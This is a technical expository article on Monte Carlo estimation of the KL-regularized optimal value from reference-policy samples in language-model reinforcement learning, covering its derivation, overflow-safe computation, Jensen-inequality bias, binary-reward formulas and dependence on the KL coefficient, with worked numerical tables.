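# Monte Carlo estimation of the KL-regularized optimal value from reference-policy samples

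## The optimal value and its estimate from reference samples

Reinforcement learning is a common last stage in training a large language model. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring rule gives each response a number called its reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. The reward can come from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, or from a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem. Maximizing the reward alone tends to damage the model, which learns to write strange text that happens to score well and loses skills that the reward does not measure. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the trained model departs from a frozen earlier version.

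With that penalty, the highest score any model could reach on a given prompt is exactly the logarithm of an average over responses from the frozen model, so anyone who can sample from that model and score the samples can estimate it. Some recent training and decoding methods depend on this estimate, sometimes with as few as eight samples per prompt.

### The objective for one prompt

Fix a prompt $x$. A policy $\pi$ is a language model viewed as a probability distribution over whole responses: $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$ when it receives $x$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen model. In the classical pipeline it is the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, that is, after training on example answers. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward. The KL-regularized objective is

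$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The second quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the reference policy. It is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference policy. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the new policy can produce a response that has zero probability under the reference policy. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits.

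The KL coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly a quarter of the time, and a new policy produces only those correct answers, in the same proportions as before. Each of its responses is now four times as likely, so the divergence is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, an incorrect one earns 0, and $\beta = 0.5$, the new policy has an expected reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.69, for a score of 0.31. The reference policy has no penalty and scores 0.25, only 0.06 less. A more moderate shift toward correct answers scores higher than either.

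*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the standard reason for penalizing divergence from the reference policy, which is partly statistical. A learned reward model is only trustworthy near the kind of text it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the policy in that region.

### The optimum and its value

The quickest derivation starts from the answer and checks it. Take the reference policy, multiply the probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and divide by whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one:

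$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right].$$

This $\pi^*$ is the tilted distribution, and the constant $Z(x)$ is the partition function. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

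Now substitute this expression for $r$ into the objective of an arbitrary policy $\pi$. The terms in $\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\beta \ln \frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not involve $\pi$. The second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative for every other policy. So the tilted distribution is the unique optimum, and the score it attains, the optimal value, is

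$$V^*(x) = \beta \ln Z(x) = \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right].$$

The argument uses only the fact that KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, emphasizes that the result requires no differentiation or Lagrange multipliers. It does require $Z$ to be finite, which holds whenever the reward has an upper bound. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know $\pi^*$ as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived it in the 2000s for problems with KL costs, and Dymetman says the fine-tuning literature "largely rediscovered" it.

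The identity covers bad policies as well as the best one. Any policy falls short of the optimum by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, a relation that *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) lists as a standard fact. Apply it to the reference policy, which pays no penalty and so scores its plain average reward:

$$V^*(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

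*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) builds a training method on this version, which implies that $V^*$ is never below the reference policy's average reward. $V^*$ is also never above the highest reward available on the prompt, because an average of $e^{r/\beta}$ cannot exceed its largest term.

### Sampling from the reference policy is enough

$V^*$ measures how well the best possible policy would do. Nobody has that policy at the start of training, but $V^*$ can be estimated from samples of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model already available, because the expectation in $Z$ is over $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

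Computing the expectation exactly is out of the question. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens each. A sample average is the obvious substitute. Draw $N$ independent responses $y_1, \dots, y_N$ from the reference policy, score each one, and compute

$$\hat V(x) = \beta \ln \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta} \right).$$

This is the log-mean-exp estimate. The average inside the logarithm is correct in expectation, but its logarithm is too low on average.

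*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates $V^*$ for every training prompt before training begins. This is possible because $V^*$ does not change as long as the reference policy stays fixed. The estimation can run in parallel on software built for fast generation, and it requires no gradients. The more common algorithms PPO and GRPO instead compare each response with the average reward of the current policy. That average changes with every update, so they need either a second network to track it or several fresh responses to each prompt.

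The optimal value changes when the reference policy changes. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, use a recent copy of the model being trained as the reference and replace it at intervals. They discard all stored responses at each replacement, so every $\hat V$ comes from samples of a single policy. The algebra above still holds with the recent copy as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

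### Computing the estimate without overflow

Evaluating the formula directly fails for small $\beta$ because the exponentials overflow. A reward of 1 requires computing $e^{100}$ when $\beta = 0.01$ and $e^{1000}$ when $\beta = 0.001$. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) tabulates the largest $x$ for which $e^x$ does not overflow in each number format: about 11 in half precision (fp16), 88.7 in single and 710 in double. With a 0/1 reward, $e^{1/\beta}$ therefore overflows fp16 once $\beta$ drops below about 0.09.

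The cure is to subtract the largest reward first. With $M = \max_i r(x,y_i)$,

$$\hat V(x) = M + \beta \ln \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{(r(x,y_i) - M)/\beta} \right).$$

This is the same number, since the factor $e^{M/\beta}$ has only moved outside the logarithm. The largest exponent is now 0, so its term is exactly 1. Other terms may be so small that the computer rounds them to zero, but they are negligible next to 1. The shift also prevents the whole sum from rounding to zero. Learned reward models can give negative scores, and if every score is around −5 with $\beta = 0.01$, all the unshifted exponentials become zero in single precision and the logarithm returns minus infinity. Blanchard and colleagues analyzed the rounding errors and found the shifted formula about as accurate as the plain one.

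Library functions such as SciPy's `logsumexp` apply this shift, but they return the logarithm of a sum, so one must subtract $\ln N$ to get the logarithm of the mean. Omitting this subtraction raises every estimate by $\beta \ln N$.

The shifted form also shows the range of the estimate. The sum inside the logarithm lies between 1 and $N$, so $\hat V$ lies between $M - \beta \ln N$ and $M$, the highest reward in the sample.

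### Right-or-wrong rewards

Much of the work on mathematics and code uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The whole distribution of rewards then comes down to one number, the success rate $p$, which is the probability that the reference policy answers the prompt correctly. A correct response contributes $e^{1/\beta}$ to the average and a wrong one contributes $e^0 = 1$, so

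$$Z = (1-p) + p\,e^{1/\beta}, \qquad V^* = \beta \ln\left(1 + p\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)\right).$$

A response drawn from the tilted distribution is correct with probability $p\,e^{1/\beta}/Z$. Tilting changes the total probability of correct and wrong responses but keeps the reference policy's proportions within each group. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such elementary formulas are specific to two-valued rewards; with general bounded rewards, the same quantities exist but have no closed form.

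The estimate simplifies in the same way. If $k$ of the $N$ samples are correct, then

$$\hat V = \beta \ln\left(1 + \frac{k}{N}\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)\right),$$

which is the formula for $V^*$ with the observed fraction $k/N$ in place of $p$. Nothing else about the samples matters. For a given $N$ and $\beta$ the estimate can take only $N+1$ different values, from 0 when every sample is wrong to 1 when every sample is right.

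Take $N = 8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the settings Brantley and colleagues chose for estimating $V^*$, and suppose two of the eight responses are correct. Then $e^{1/\beta} = e^2 \approx 7.389$. The two correct responses contribute 14.778 to the sum and the six wrong ones contribute 6, for a total of 20.778. Dividing by 8 gives 2.597, whose logarithm is 0.954, and half of that is

$$\hat V \approx 0.477.$$

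The shifted formula gives the same value. With $M = 1$, the sum is $2 + 6e^{-2} \approx 2.812$, and the logarithm of one eighth of it is $-1.046$. Adding half of that to $M$ gives $1 - 0.523 = 0.477$.

If the success rate really is 0.25, then 0.477 is also the true optimal value, and it completes the earlier example of the policy that writes only correct answers:

| Policy | Success rate | KL from reference (nats) | Penalty at β = 0.5 | Score |
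|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Correct answers only | 1.00 | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0.307 |
| Tilted distribution | 0.711 | 0.468 | 0.234 | 0.477 |

The optimal policy at this KL coefficient is still wrong 29% of the time, because raising its accuracy further would increase the KL penalty by more than the expected reward. The estimate also varies considerably depending on which responses are sampled. One correct response out of eight would have given 0.294, and three would have given 0.611.

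### Who needs the number

Methods that fit log-probability ratios to rewards need it. Rearranging the definition of $\pi^*$ gives

$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - V^*(x).$$

The right-hand side is the optimal advantage of a response. In the worked case it is $+0.523$ for a correct answer and $-0.477$ for a wrong one. A regression method adjusts the trained policy until its log-ratio matches this target, so it needs $V^*$ or a substitute to compute the target. *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method, DRO, in these terms. Unlike DRO, Brantley and colleagues' A\*-PO uses an estimate $\hat V$ computed from reference samples. Decoders that steer the model token by token without changing its weights also need $V^*$, but for unfinished responses, with the average taken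 over the reference policy's completions of the text so far. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a decoder of this kind and writes $\eta$ for $\beta$.

Methods that compare two responses to the same prompt can do without it. The best known is the one that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which trains on pairs of responses that people have ranked. It assumes that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards. Write each reward as $\beta$ times its log-ratio plus $\beta \ln Z(x)$, and subtract:

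$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

The partition function depends on the prompt and not on the response, so it cancels in the difference between two responses to the same prompt. The same cancellation works with numerical rewards as well as human rankings. REBEL, which Zhang classes as the pairwise form of the regression above, fits the difference in log-ratios to the difference in numerical rewards. Both methods need two responses to every prompt, because with only one there is nothing to subtract and $\ln Z$ stays in the equation.

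## Why the estimate is too low on average

The downward bias of $\hat V$ comes entirely from the logarithm. To see this, write $W = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ for the weight of a response $y$ from the reference policy, and $\hat Z$ for the average weight of $N$ independent responses:

$$\hat Z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_i, \qquad \hat V = \beta \ln \hat Z, \qquad V^* = \beta \ln Z.$$

Each $W_i$ has expectation $Z$ by definition. The expectation of an average is the average of the expectations, so $\mathbb{E}[\hat Z] = Z$ for every $N$.

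The logarithm is a concave function, meaning that its graph bends downward. An overestimate of $Z$ therefore raises the logarithm by less than an equally large underestimate lowers it. Suppose $\hat Z$ is equally likely to be 1 or 3. Its mean is 2, and $\ln 2 = 0.693$, but the mean of $\ln 1$ and $\ln 3$ is only 0.549. Jensen's inequality is the general statement: for a concave function, the average of the function's values is never more than the function's value at the average. Here it gives

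$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V] = \beta\, \mathbb{E}[\ln \hat Z] \;\le\; \beta \ln \mathbb{E}[\hat Z] = V^*.$$

The same inequality was already in use for generative models of images. The log-probability that such a model assigns to an image is the logarithm of an average that nobody can compute exactly. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, replaced the exact average with a sample average and trained the model to maximize the resulting lower bound. *Filtering Variational Objectives* (2017) generalizes the argument to the logarithm of any positive, unbiased estimator. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, apply the inequality to the case here, where the weights $e^{r/\beta}$ are averaged over reference responses.

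*On importance-weighted autoencoders* (2019) adds that the inequality is strict unless the target distribution and the sampling distribution are the same. Here the target is $\pi^*$ and the samples come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the two are the same only if every response to the prompt earns the same reward. In that case a single sample gives $V^*$ exactly. Otherwise $\hat V$ is too low on average, however large $N$ is.

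### An exact example

With a 0/1 reward there are only $N+1$ possible estimates, so the bias can be computed without simulation. Take a prompt that the reference policy answers correctly 10% of the time, with $N = 8$ and $\beta = 0.5$ as before. Then $Z = 1 + 0.1 \times 6.389 = 1.639$ and $V^* = 0.247$. The number of correct responses $k$ has a binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(k) = \binom{8}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{8-k}.$$

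| Correct responses out of 8 | Probability | $\hat Z$ | $\hat V$ | $\hat V - V^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.430 | 1.000 | 0.000 | −0.247 |
| 1 | 0.383 | 1.799 | 0.294 | +0.046 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 2.597 | 0.477 | +0.230 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 3.396 | 0.611 | +0.364 |

The probability of four or more correct responses is 0.5%. Each additional correct response adds the same 0.799 to $\hat Z$, but the additions to $\hat V$ shrink from 0.294 for the first to 0.184 for the second and 0.134 for the third. Weighting all nine possible values by their probabilities gives a mean $\hat Z$ of 1.639, exactly $Z$, and a mean $\hat V$ of 0.207, which is a bias of −0.040.

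On this prompt, $\hat V$ is more likely to be too high than too low. It is zero 43% of the time, when no sampled response is correct, and above $V^*$ the other 57%. When at least one response is correct, the estimate averages 0.364, which is 0.117 too high. The estimates of zero are too low by 0.247. The bias is negative because 43% of 0.247 is more than 57% of 0.117.

Here "bias" has its usual statistical meaning, the average error over repeated draws. Brantley and colleagues also use it for $|\hat V - V^*|$, the size of the error in a single estimate. On this prompt that size is never smaller than 0.046, even though the average error is only −0.040.

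Large overestimates are rare whatever the reward distribution looks like. By Markov's inequality, a positive random quantity reaches $c$ times its mean with probability at most $1/c$. Burda and colleagues apply this to $\hat Z$, and in the present notation their result is

$$\Pr(\hat V \ge V^* + t) \le e^{-t/\beta}.$$

The bound is loose here, allowing a probability of up to 63% for an overestimate of 0.230 or more when the true probability is 19%. No matching inequality holds for underestimates. If the sample misses all the rare high-reward responses, $\hat V$ can be too low by as much as the range of the rewards permits.

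### The size of the bias

For large $N$ the bias has a simple formula. Let $\delta = (\hat Z - Z)/Z$ be the relative error of the sample average. Expanding the logarithm to second order gives

$$\ln \hat Z = \ln Z + \ln(1 + \delta) \approx \ln Z + \delta - \frac{\delta^2}{2}.$$

Now take expectations. The linear term vanishes because $\hat Z$ is unbiased. The variance of an average of $N$ independent draws is $1/N$ times the variance of one draw, so $\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \mathrm{Var}(W)/(N Z^2)$. Multiplying by $\beta$,

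$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V] - V^* \approx -\frac{\beta\, \mathrm{Var}(W)}{2 N Z^2}.$$

*Optimal Variance Control of the Score Function Gradient Estimator* (2020) uses the same expansion and justifies dropping the higher-order terms by the central limit theorem, since $\hat Z$ concentrates around $Z$ as $N$ grows and higher powers of the error become negligible. Domke and Sheldon (2018), in *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference*, proved that $N$ times the gap between $\ln Z$ and $\mathbb{E}[\ln \hat Z]$ converges to $\mathrm{Var}(W)/(2Z^2)$. Their theorem requires $W$ to have a finite moment of some order above two and the expectation of $1/\hat Z$ to stay bounded as $N$ grows. Both conditions hold when rewards are bounded, since $W$ then lies between two positive constants.

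Cheng and colleagues give an inequality that bounds the bias at every $N$, including $N = 8$, which a limit theorem does not do. They obtain it by replacing $Z$ in the formula with the smallest possible weight, which is 1 for a 0/1 reward. In the example, the bound on the size of the bias is 0.115, almost three times the true size.

The ratio $\mathrm{Var}(W)/Z^2$ has a direct interpretation. By the definition of $\pi^*$, $W/Z$ is the probability ratio $\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Under the reference policy this ratio has mean 1. Its variance is the chi-squared divergence of $\pi^*$ from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

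$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(W)}{Z^2} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right] = \chi^2(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

So the bias is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V] - V^* \approx -\frac{\beta\, \chi^2}{2N}.$$

The bias therefore depends on how far the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the responses that $\pi^*$ makes much more probable are rare under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a small sample will usually contain too few of them, and occasionally too many. Domke and Sheldon note the same link between variance and chi-squared divergence for general sampling distributions. In *DISA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) state the result for a language model's partition function and call the same quantity the squared coefficient of variation of the weights.

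In the example, the probability ratio is 4.509 for a correct response and 0.610 for a wrong one. That gives

$$\chi^2 = 0.1 \times (4.509 - 1)^2 + 0.9 \times (0.610 - 1)^2 = 1.231 + 0.137 = 1.368.$$

Correct responses make up only a tenth of the draws but contribute nine tenths of the divergence. The predicted bias is $-0.5 \times 1.368 / 16 = -0.043$, close to the exact value of $-0.040$.

### Bias and random error

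The linear term in the expansion averages to zero, but for any one sample it is usually the largest part of the error. Keeping only that term, $\hat V - V^* \approx \beta\delta$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V) \approx \frac{\beta^2 \chi^2}{N}.$$

The standard deviation is the square root of this variance, $\beta\sqrt{\chi^2/N}$. For the example, the formula gives 0.207 and the exact binomial calculation gives 0.197, so the random error on this prompt is about five times the bias.

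The ratio of the bias to the standard deviation is approximately

$$\frac{|\text{bias}|}{\text{standard deviation}} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N}}.$$

Quadrupling the number of samples cuts the bias to a quarter but the standard deviation only to a half, so at large $N$ almost all of the error in a single estimate is random. In *Debiasing Evidence Approximations*, Nowozin (2018) derived the corresponding bias and variance expressions for the image-model bound and used them to build a family of corrections.

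The bias still matters when estimates are averaged over many prompts, because the biases all have the same sign, while the random errors are independent and largely cancel. For 1,000 prompts like the one above, the average of $\hat V$ would have a standard deviation of about 0.006, but its bias would still be −0.040.

These formulas assume that $\delta$ is small, which requires $\chi^2/N$ to be well below 1. This ratio is 0.17 in the example, but it can be far larger when $\beta$ is small and correct answers are rare, and the approximation then fails.

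Wang and colleagues measured how the error falls with sample size on about 500 mathematics prompts. For each prompt, they took 32 responses from a larger model, reweighted them to estimate the reference policy's $Z$, and treated the estimate from all 32 as the truth. They then recomputed the estimate many times from random subsets. Going from 2 responses to 8 lowered the average variance of $\ln \hat Z$ by about 75% and the median relative error of $\hat Z$ by about 50%. These drops are consistent with a variance proportional to $1/N$ and a typical error proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

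The match is slightly worse than it looks because the subsets come from the same 32 responses that define the true value, which makes the larger subsets look more accurate than they are. After accounting for this overlap, the predicted falls are 80% and 55%. Wang and colleagues call their relative error a "relative bias", but it is an absolute deviation of $\hat Z$, which is unbiased before the logarithm is taken. The measurements support the formula for random error but don't test the $-\beta\chi^2/(2N)$ term.

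### More samples never lower the expected estimate

The expansion applies only to large $N$, but Burda and colleagues proved that, for every $N$, the expected estimate never falls when samples are added. Their proof uses Jensen's inequality a second time, on subsets of the samples.

Take $N$ responses and delete one at random. Each of the $N$ possible subsets has its own average weight, and the mean of those $N$ averages is the average weight of the full sample. The logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of the full average is at least as large as the mean of the subsets' logarithms. This holds for any particular sample, and therefore also in expectation. But a random subset of $N-1$ independent responses is itself just a set of $N-1$ independent responses. Hence, with a subscript for the sample size,

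$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_N] \ge \mathbb{E}[\hat V_{N-1}].$$

In the earlier case, two of eight responses were correct and $\hat V = 0.477$. Deleting a correct response leaves one correct out of seven and lowers the estimate to 0.324. Deleting a wrong one leaves two correct out of seven and raises it to 0.519. Two of the eight possible deletions remove a correct response and six remove a wrong one, so the mean estimate over the eight subsets is 0.471, a little below 0.477.

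The result holds in expectation, but a particular estimate can easily fall as more responses are sampled. For example, one correct response out of four gives an estimate of 0.477. If the next four responses are all wrong, the estimate drops to 0.294.

At $N = 1$ the exponential and the logarithm cancel, and $\hat V$ is simply the reward of the one response. Its expectation is the reference policy's average reward. By the identity for $V^*$ given earlier, the bias at $N = 1$ is exactly $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)$. At the other end, Burda and colleagues show that the expected estimate converges to the true value if the weights are bounded. For the prompt with $p = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, exact binomial calculation gives these values along the way:

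| $N$ | Mean of $\hat V$ | Exact bias | Bias from the expansion | Exact standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | −0.147 | −0.342 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.139 | −0.108 | −0.171 | 0.288 |
| 4 | 0.177 | −0.070 | −0.085 | 0.251 |
| 8 | 0.207 | −0.040 | −0.043 | 0.197 |
| 16 | 0.226 | −0.021 | −0.021 | 0.145 |

The expansion is more than twice too large at $N = 1$ and good to three decimal places at $N = 16$.

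All the samples for a prompt should therefore go into one average before the logarithm is taken. Two separate estimates from four responses each have a mean of 0.177, and averaging them leaves the mean at 0.177. Pooling the same eight responses raises it to 0.207. Wang and colleagues warn against the extreme version, which takes the logarithm of every weight and then averages. The bias of that estimator does not shrink as $N$ grows. With reference samples, $\beta \ln W_i$ is the reward $r(x,y_i)$, so the procedure estimates the average reward, which is 0.1 here.

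### What the expected estimate measures

The expected estimate is also related to a policy $\pi_N$, which draws $N$ responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and outputs one of them, chosen with probability proportional to its weight $e^{r/\beta}$. This policy is the reference policy when $N = 1$ and approaches $\pi^*$ as $N$ grows.

Domke and Sheldon show that the gap between $\ln Z$ and $\mathbb{E}[\ln \hat Z]$ is exactly a KL divergence between two distributions over whole batches of $N$ responses. One is the batch that this procedure produces, with the chosen response listed first. The other has a first response from $\pi^*$ and $N-1$ ordinary reference responses after it. The divergence between whole batches is at least as large as the divergence between their first responses alone, so

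$$V^* - \mathbb{E}[\hat V_N] \;\ge\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The right-hand side is precisely the amount by which $\pi_N$ falls short of the optimum on the KL-regularized objective. Rearranging,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_N] \;\le\; J(\pi_N) \;\le\; V^*.$$

On the prompt with $p = 0.1$, the policy $\pi_8$ answers correctly 33.4% of the time. Its divergence from the reference policy is 0.202 nats, so the penalty at $\beta = 0.5$ is 0.101 and its score is 0.233. This score lies between the expected estimate of 0.207 and the optimal value of 0.247. The average $\hat V$ from eight samples underestimates the optimal value, but resampling from eight responses is guaranteed to score at least that average.

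## How the KL coefficient changes the estimate

When the KL coefficient $\beta$ is large, the weights $e^{r/\beta}$ are nearly equal, so $V^*$ is close to the reference policy's average reward. When $\beta$ is small, the highest rewards dominate, and $V^*$ approaches the best reward the reference policy can produce. Similarly, the estimate $\hat V$ moves from the sample's average reward toward its maximum as $\beta$ falls. Eight responses are often enough to estimate the average roughly but not to find a rare maximum, so the bias is much larger at small $\beta$.

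### Large coefficients: the average reward

For large $\beta$ the exponent $r/\beta$ is small, and the exponential and the logarithm both have short expansions:

$$\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right] = \ln\left(1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[r]}{\beta} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}{2\beta^2} + \dots\right) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[r]}{\beta} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[r^2] - \mathbb{E}[r]^2}{2\beta^2} + \dots$$

All expectations are over the reference policy. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives

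$$V^* \approx \mathbb{E}[r] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{2\beta}.$$

For the earlier prompt, which the reference policy answers correctly 10% of the time, the rewards have mean 0.1 and variance 0.09. At $\beta = 5$, the approximation gives 0.109 and the exact value is 0.1095. At $\beta = 0.5$, the approximation gives 0.190 and the exact value is 0.247, because the omitted terms are no longer small.

The same algebra applies to a sample. $\hat V$ is approximately $\bar r + s^2/(2\beta)$, where $\bar r$ is the sample's average reward and $s^2$ is the average squared distance of its rewards from $\bar r$. The sample average is unbiased. The sample variance $s^2$ is too small by a factor of $(N-1)/N$ on average, because it measures distances from the sample's own mean. So

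$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V] - V^* \approx -\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{2\beta N}.$$

The bias shrinks toward zero as $\beta$ grows, whatever the sample size, but the random error does not. With eight responses and $p = 0.1$, the sample average has a standard deviation of 0.106, slightly more than the average it estimates. In the limit of large $\beta$, as Ritter and colleagues note, $\hat V$ is an unbiased estimate of the sampling policy's average reward.

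### Small coefficients: the highest reward

Suppose the highest reward available on a prompt is $r_{\max}$, and the reference policy earns it with probability $q$. Those responses alone contribute $q\,e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ to $Z$, which gives $V^*$ a lower bound to go with its upper bound of $r_{\max}$:

$$r_{\max} + \beta \ln q \;\le\; V^* \;\le\; r_{\max}.$$

As $\beta$ goes to zero, $\beta \ln q$ does too, so $V^*$ tends to $r_{\max}$ however small $q$ is. At $\beta = 0.001$, $V^*$ is within 0.014 of $r_{\max}$ even if the reference policy produces the best response only once in a million draws.

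The estimate lies between $M - \beta \ln N$ and $M$, the highest reward in the sample, so it tends to $M$ as $\beta$ approaches 0. Brantley and colleagues prove this limit, and the one for large $\beta$, in an appendix. If the best response has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy, a sample of eight contains it only about eight times in a million. Otherwise $\hat V$ converges to the sample's maximum, which is lower than the true maximum.

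Some researchers use this function as a training objective because it moves smoothly from the mean to the maximum. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang et al., 2025) applies it to responses from the current policy instead of the reference policy. The paper's $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the KL coefficient $\beta$ used here. In a toy problem with 100 options, each with a fixed reward, the policy starts concentrated on a local peak with reward 0.6, while the best option pays 1.0. Training on average reward left the policy at 0.6, but training on this function with a KL coefficient of 0.25 or less took it to 1.0. The paper also proves that lowering the coefficient too far slows progress toward the best option.

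### Right-or-wrong rewards and pass@N

With a 0/1 reward, the highest reward in a sample is 1 if any response is correct and 0 otherwise. For very small $\beta$ the estimate for a single prompt is therefore close to either 0 or 1. Its expectation is the probability that at least one of $N$ responses is correct, which researchers call pass@N:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V] \to 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

Jiang and colleagues define pass@k as the expected maximum of $k$ rewards, which extends the idea to partial credit. The optimal value, meanwhile, tends to 1 whenever $p$ is positive. The bias is the difference:

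$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V] - V^* \to -(1-p)^N.$$

For $p = 0.1$ and $N = 8$, pass@8 is 0.570 and the limiting bias is −0.430. In this limit, $V^*$ is the probability that the reference policy succeeds with unlimited attempts, but the estimate uses only eight attempts.

Close to the limit, $V^*$ has a simple form. Once $p\,e^{1/\beta}$ is much larger than 1,

$$V^* \approx 1 - \beta \ln(1/p).$$

This is the score of the policy that produces only correct answers. For $p = 0.1$, its divergence from the reference policy is 2.3 nats, so at $\beta = 0.001$ the KL penalty lowers the score by only about 0.0023.

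At intermediate coefficients the formula resembles a blend of pass@k values. Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues (2026), in *DecompRL*, train models to split programming problems into separate functions, and use the log-mean-exp of the rewards as their objective. They observe that a well-chosen $\beta$ closely approximates the average of pass@1, pass@10, pass@100 and pass@1000. A calculation with $\beta = 0.12$ bears this out:

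| Success rate $p$ | Average of the four pass@k values | $V^*$ at β = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.688 | 0.724 |
| 0.01 | 0.435 | 0.450 |
| 0.001 | 0.185 | 0.197 |

Pass@k is near 0 when $k$ is well below $1/p$ and near 1 when $k$ is well above it. Its average over values of $k$ spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale is therefore roughly linear in $\ln p$, and $1 - \beta \ln(1/p)$ is also linear in $\ln p$.

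The resemblance is to $V^*$, the formula evaluated at the true success rate, and not to the expected estimate, which is the formula's average over samples. The formula is not linear in the success rate, so the two differ, although Decugis and colleagues write as if they were equal. One of their comparison runs used 48 samples and $\beta = 0.1$. With those settings and a 1% success rate, $V^*$ is 0.540, but the expected estimate is 0.241.

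### Between the limits

An exact binomial calculation for the prompt with $p = 0.1$ and $N = 8$ gives the values below. The last column is the second-order approximation $-\beta\chi^2/(2N)$ from the previous section.

| β | $V^*$ | Mean of $\hat V$ | Exact bias | Bias from the expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.147 | −0.011 | −0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.247 | 0.207 | −0.040 | −0.043 |
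| 0.2 | 0.551 | 0.366 | −0.185 | −0.099 |
| 0.1 | 0.770 | 0.466 | −0.304 | −0.056 |
| 0.01 | 0.977 | 0.559 | −0.418 | −0.006 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.568 | −0.429 | −0.0006 |

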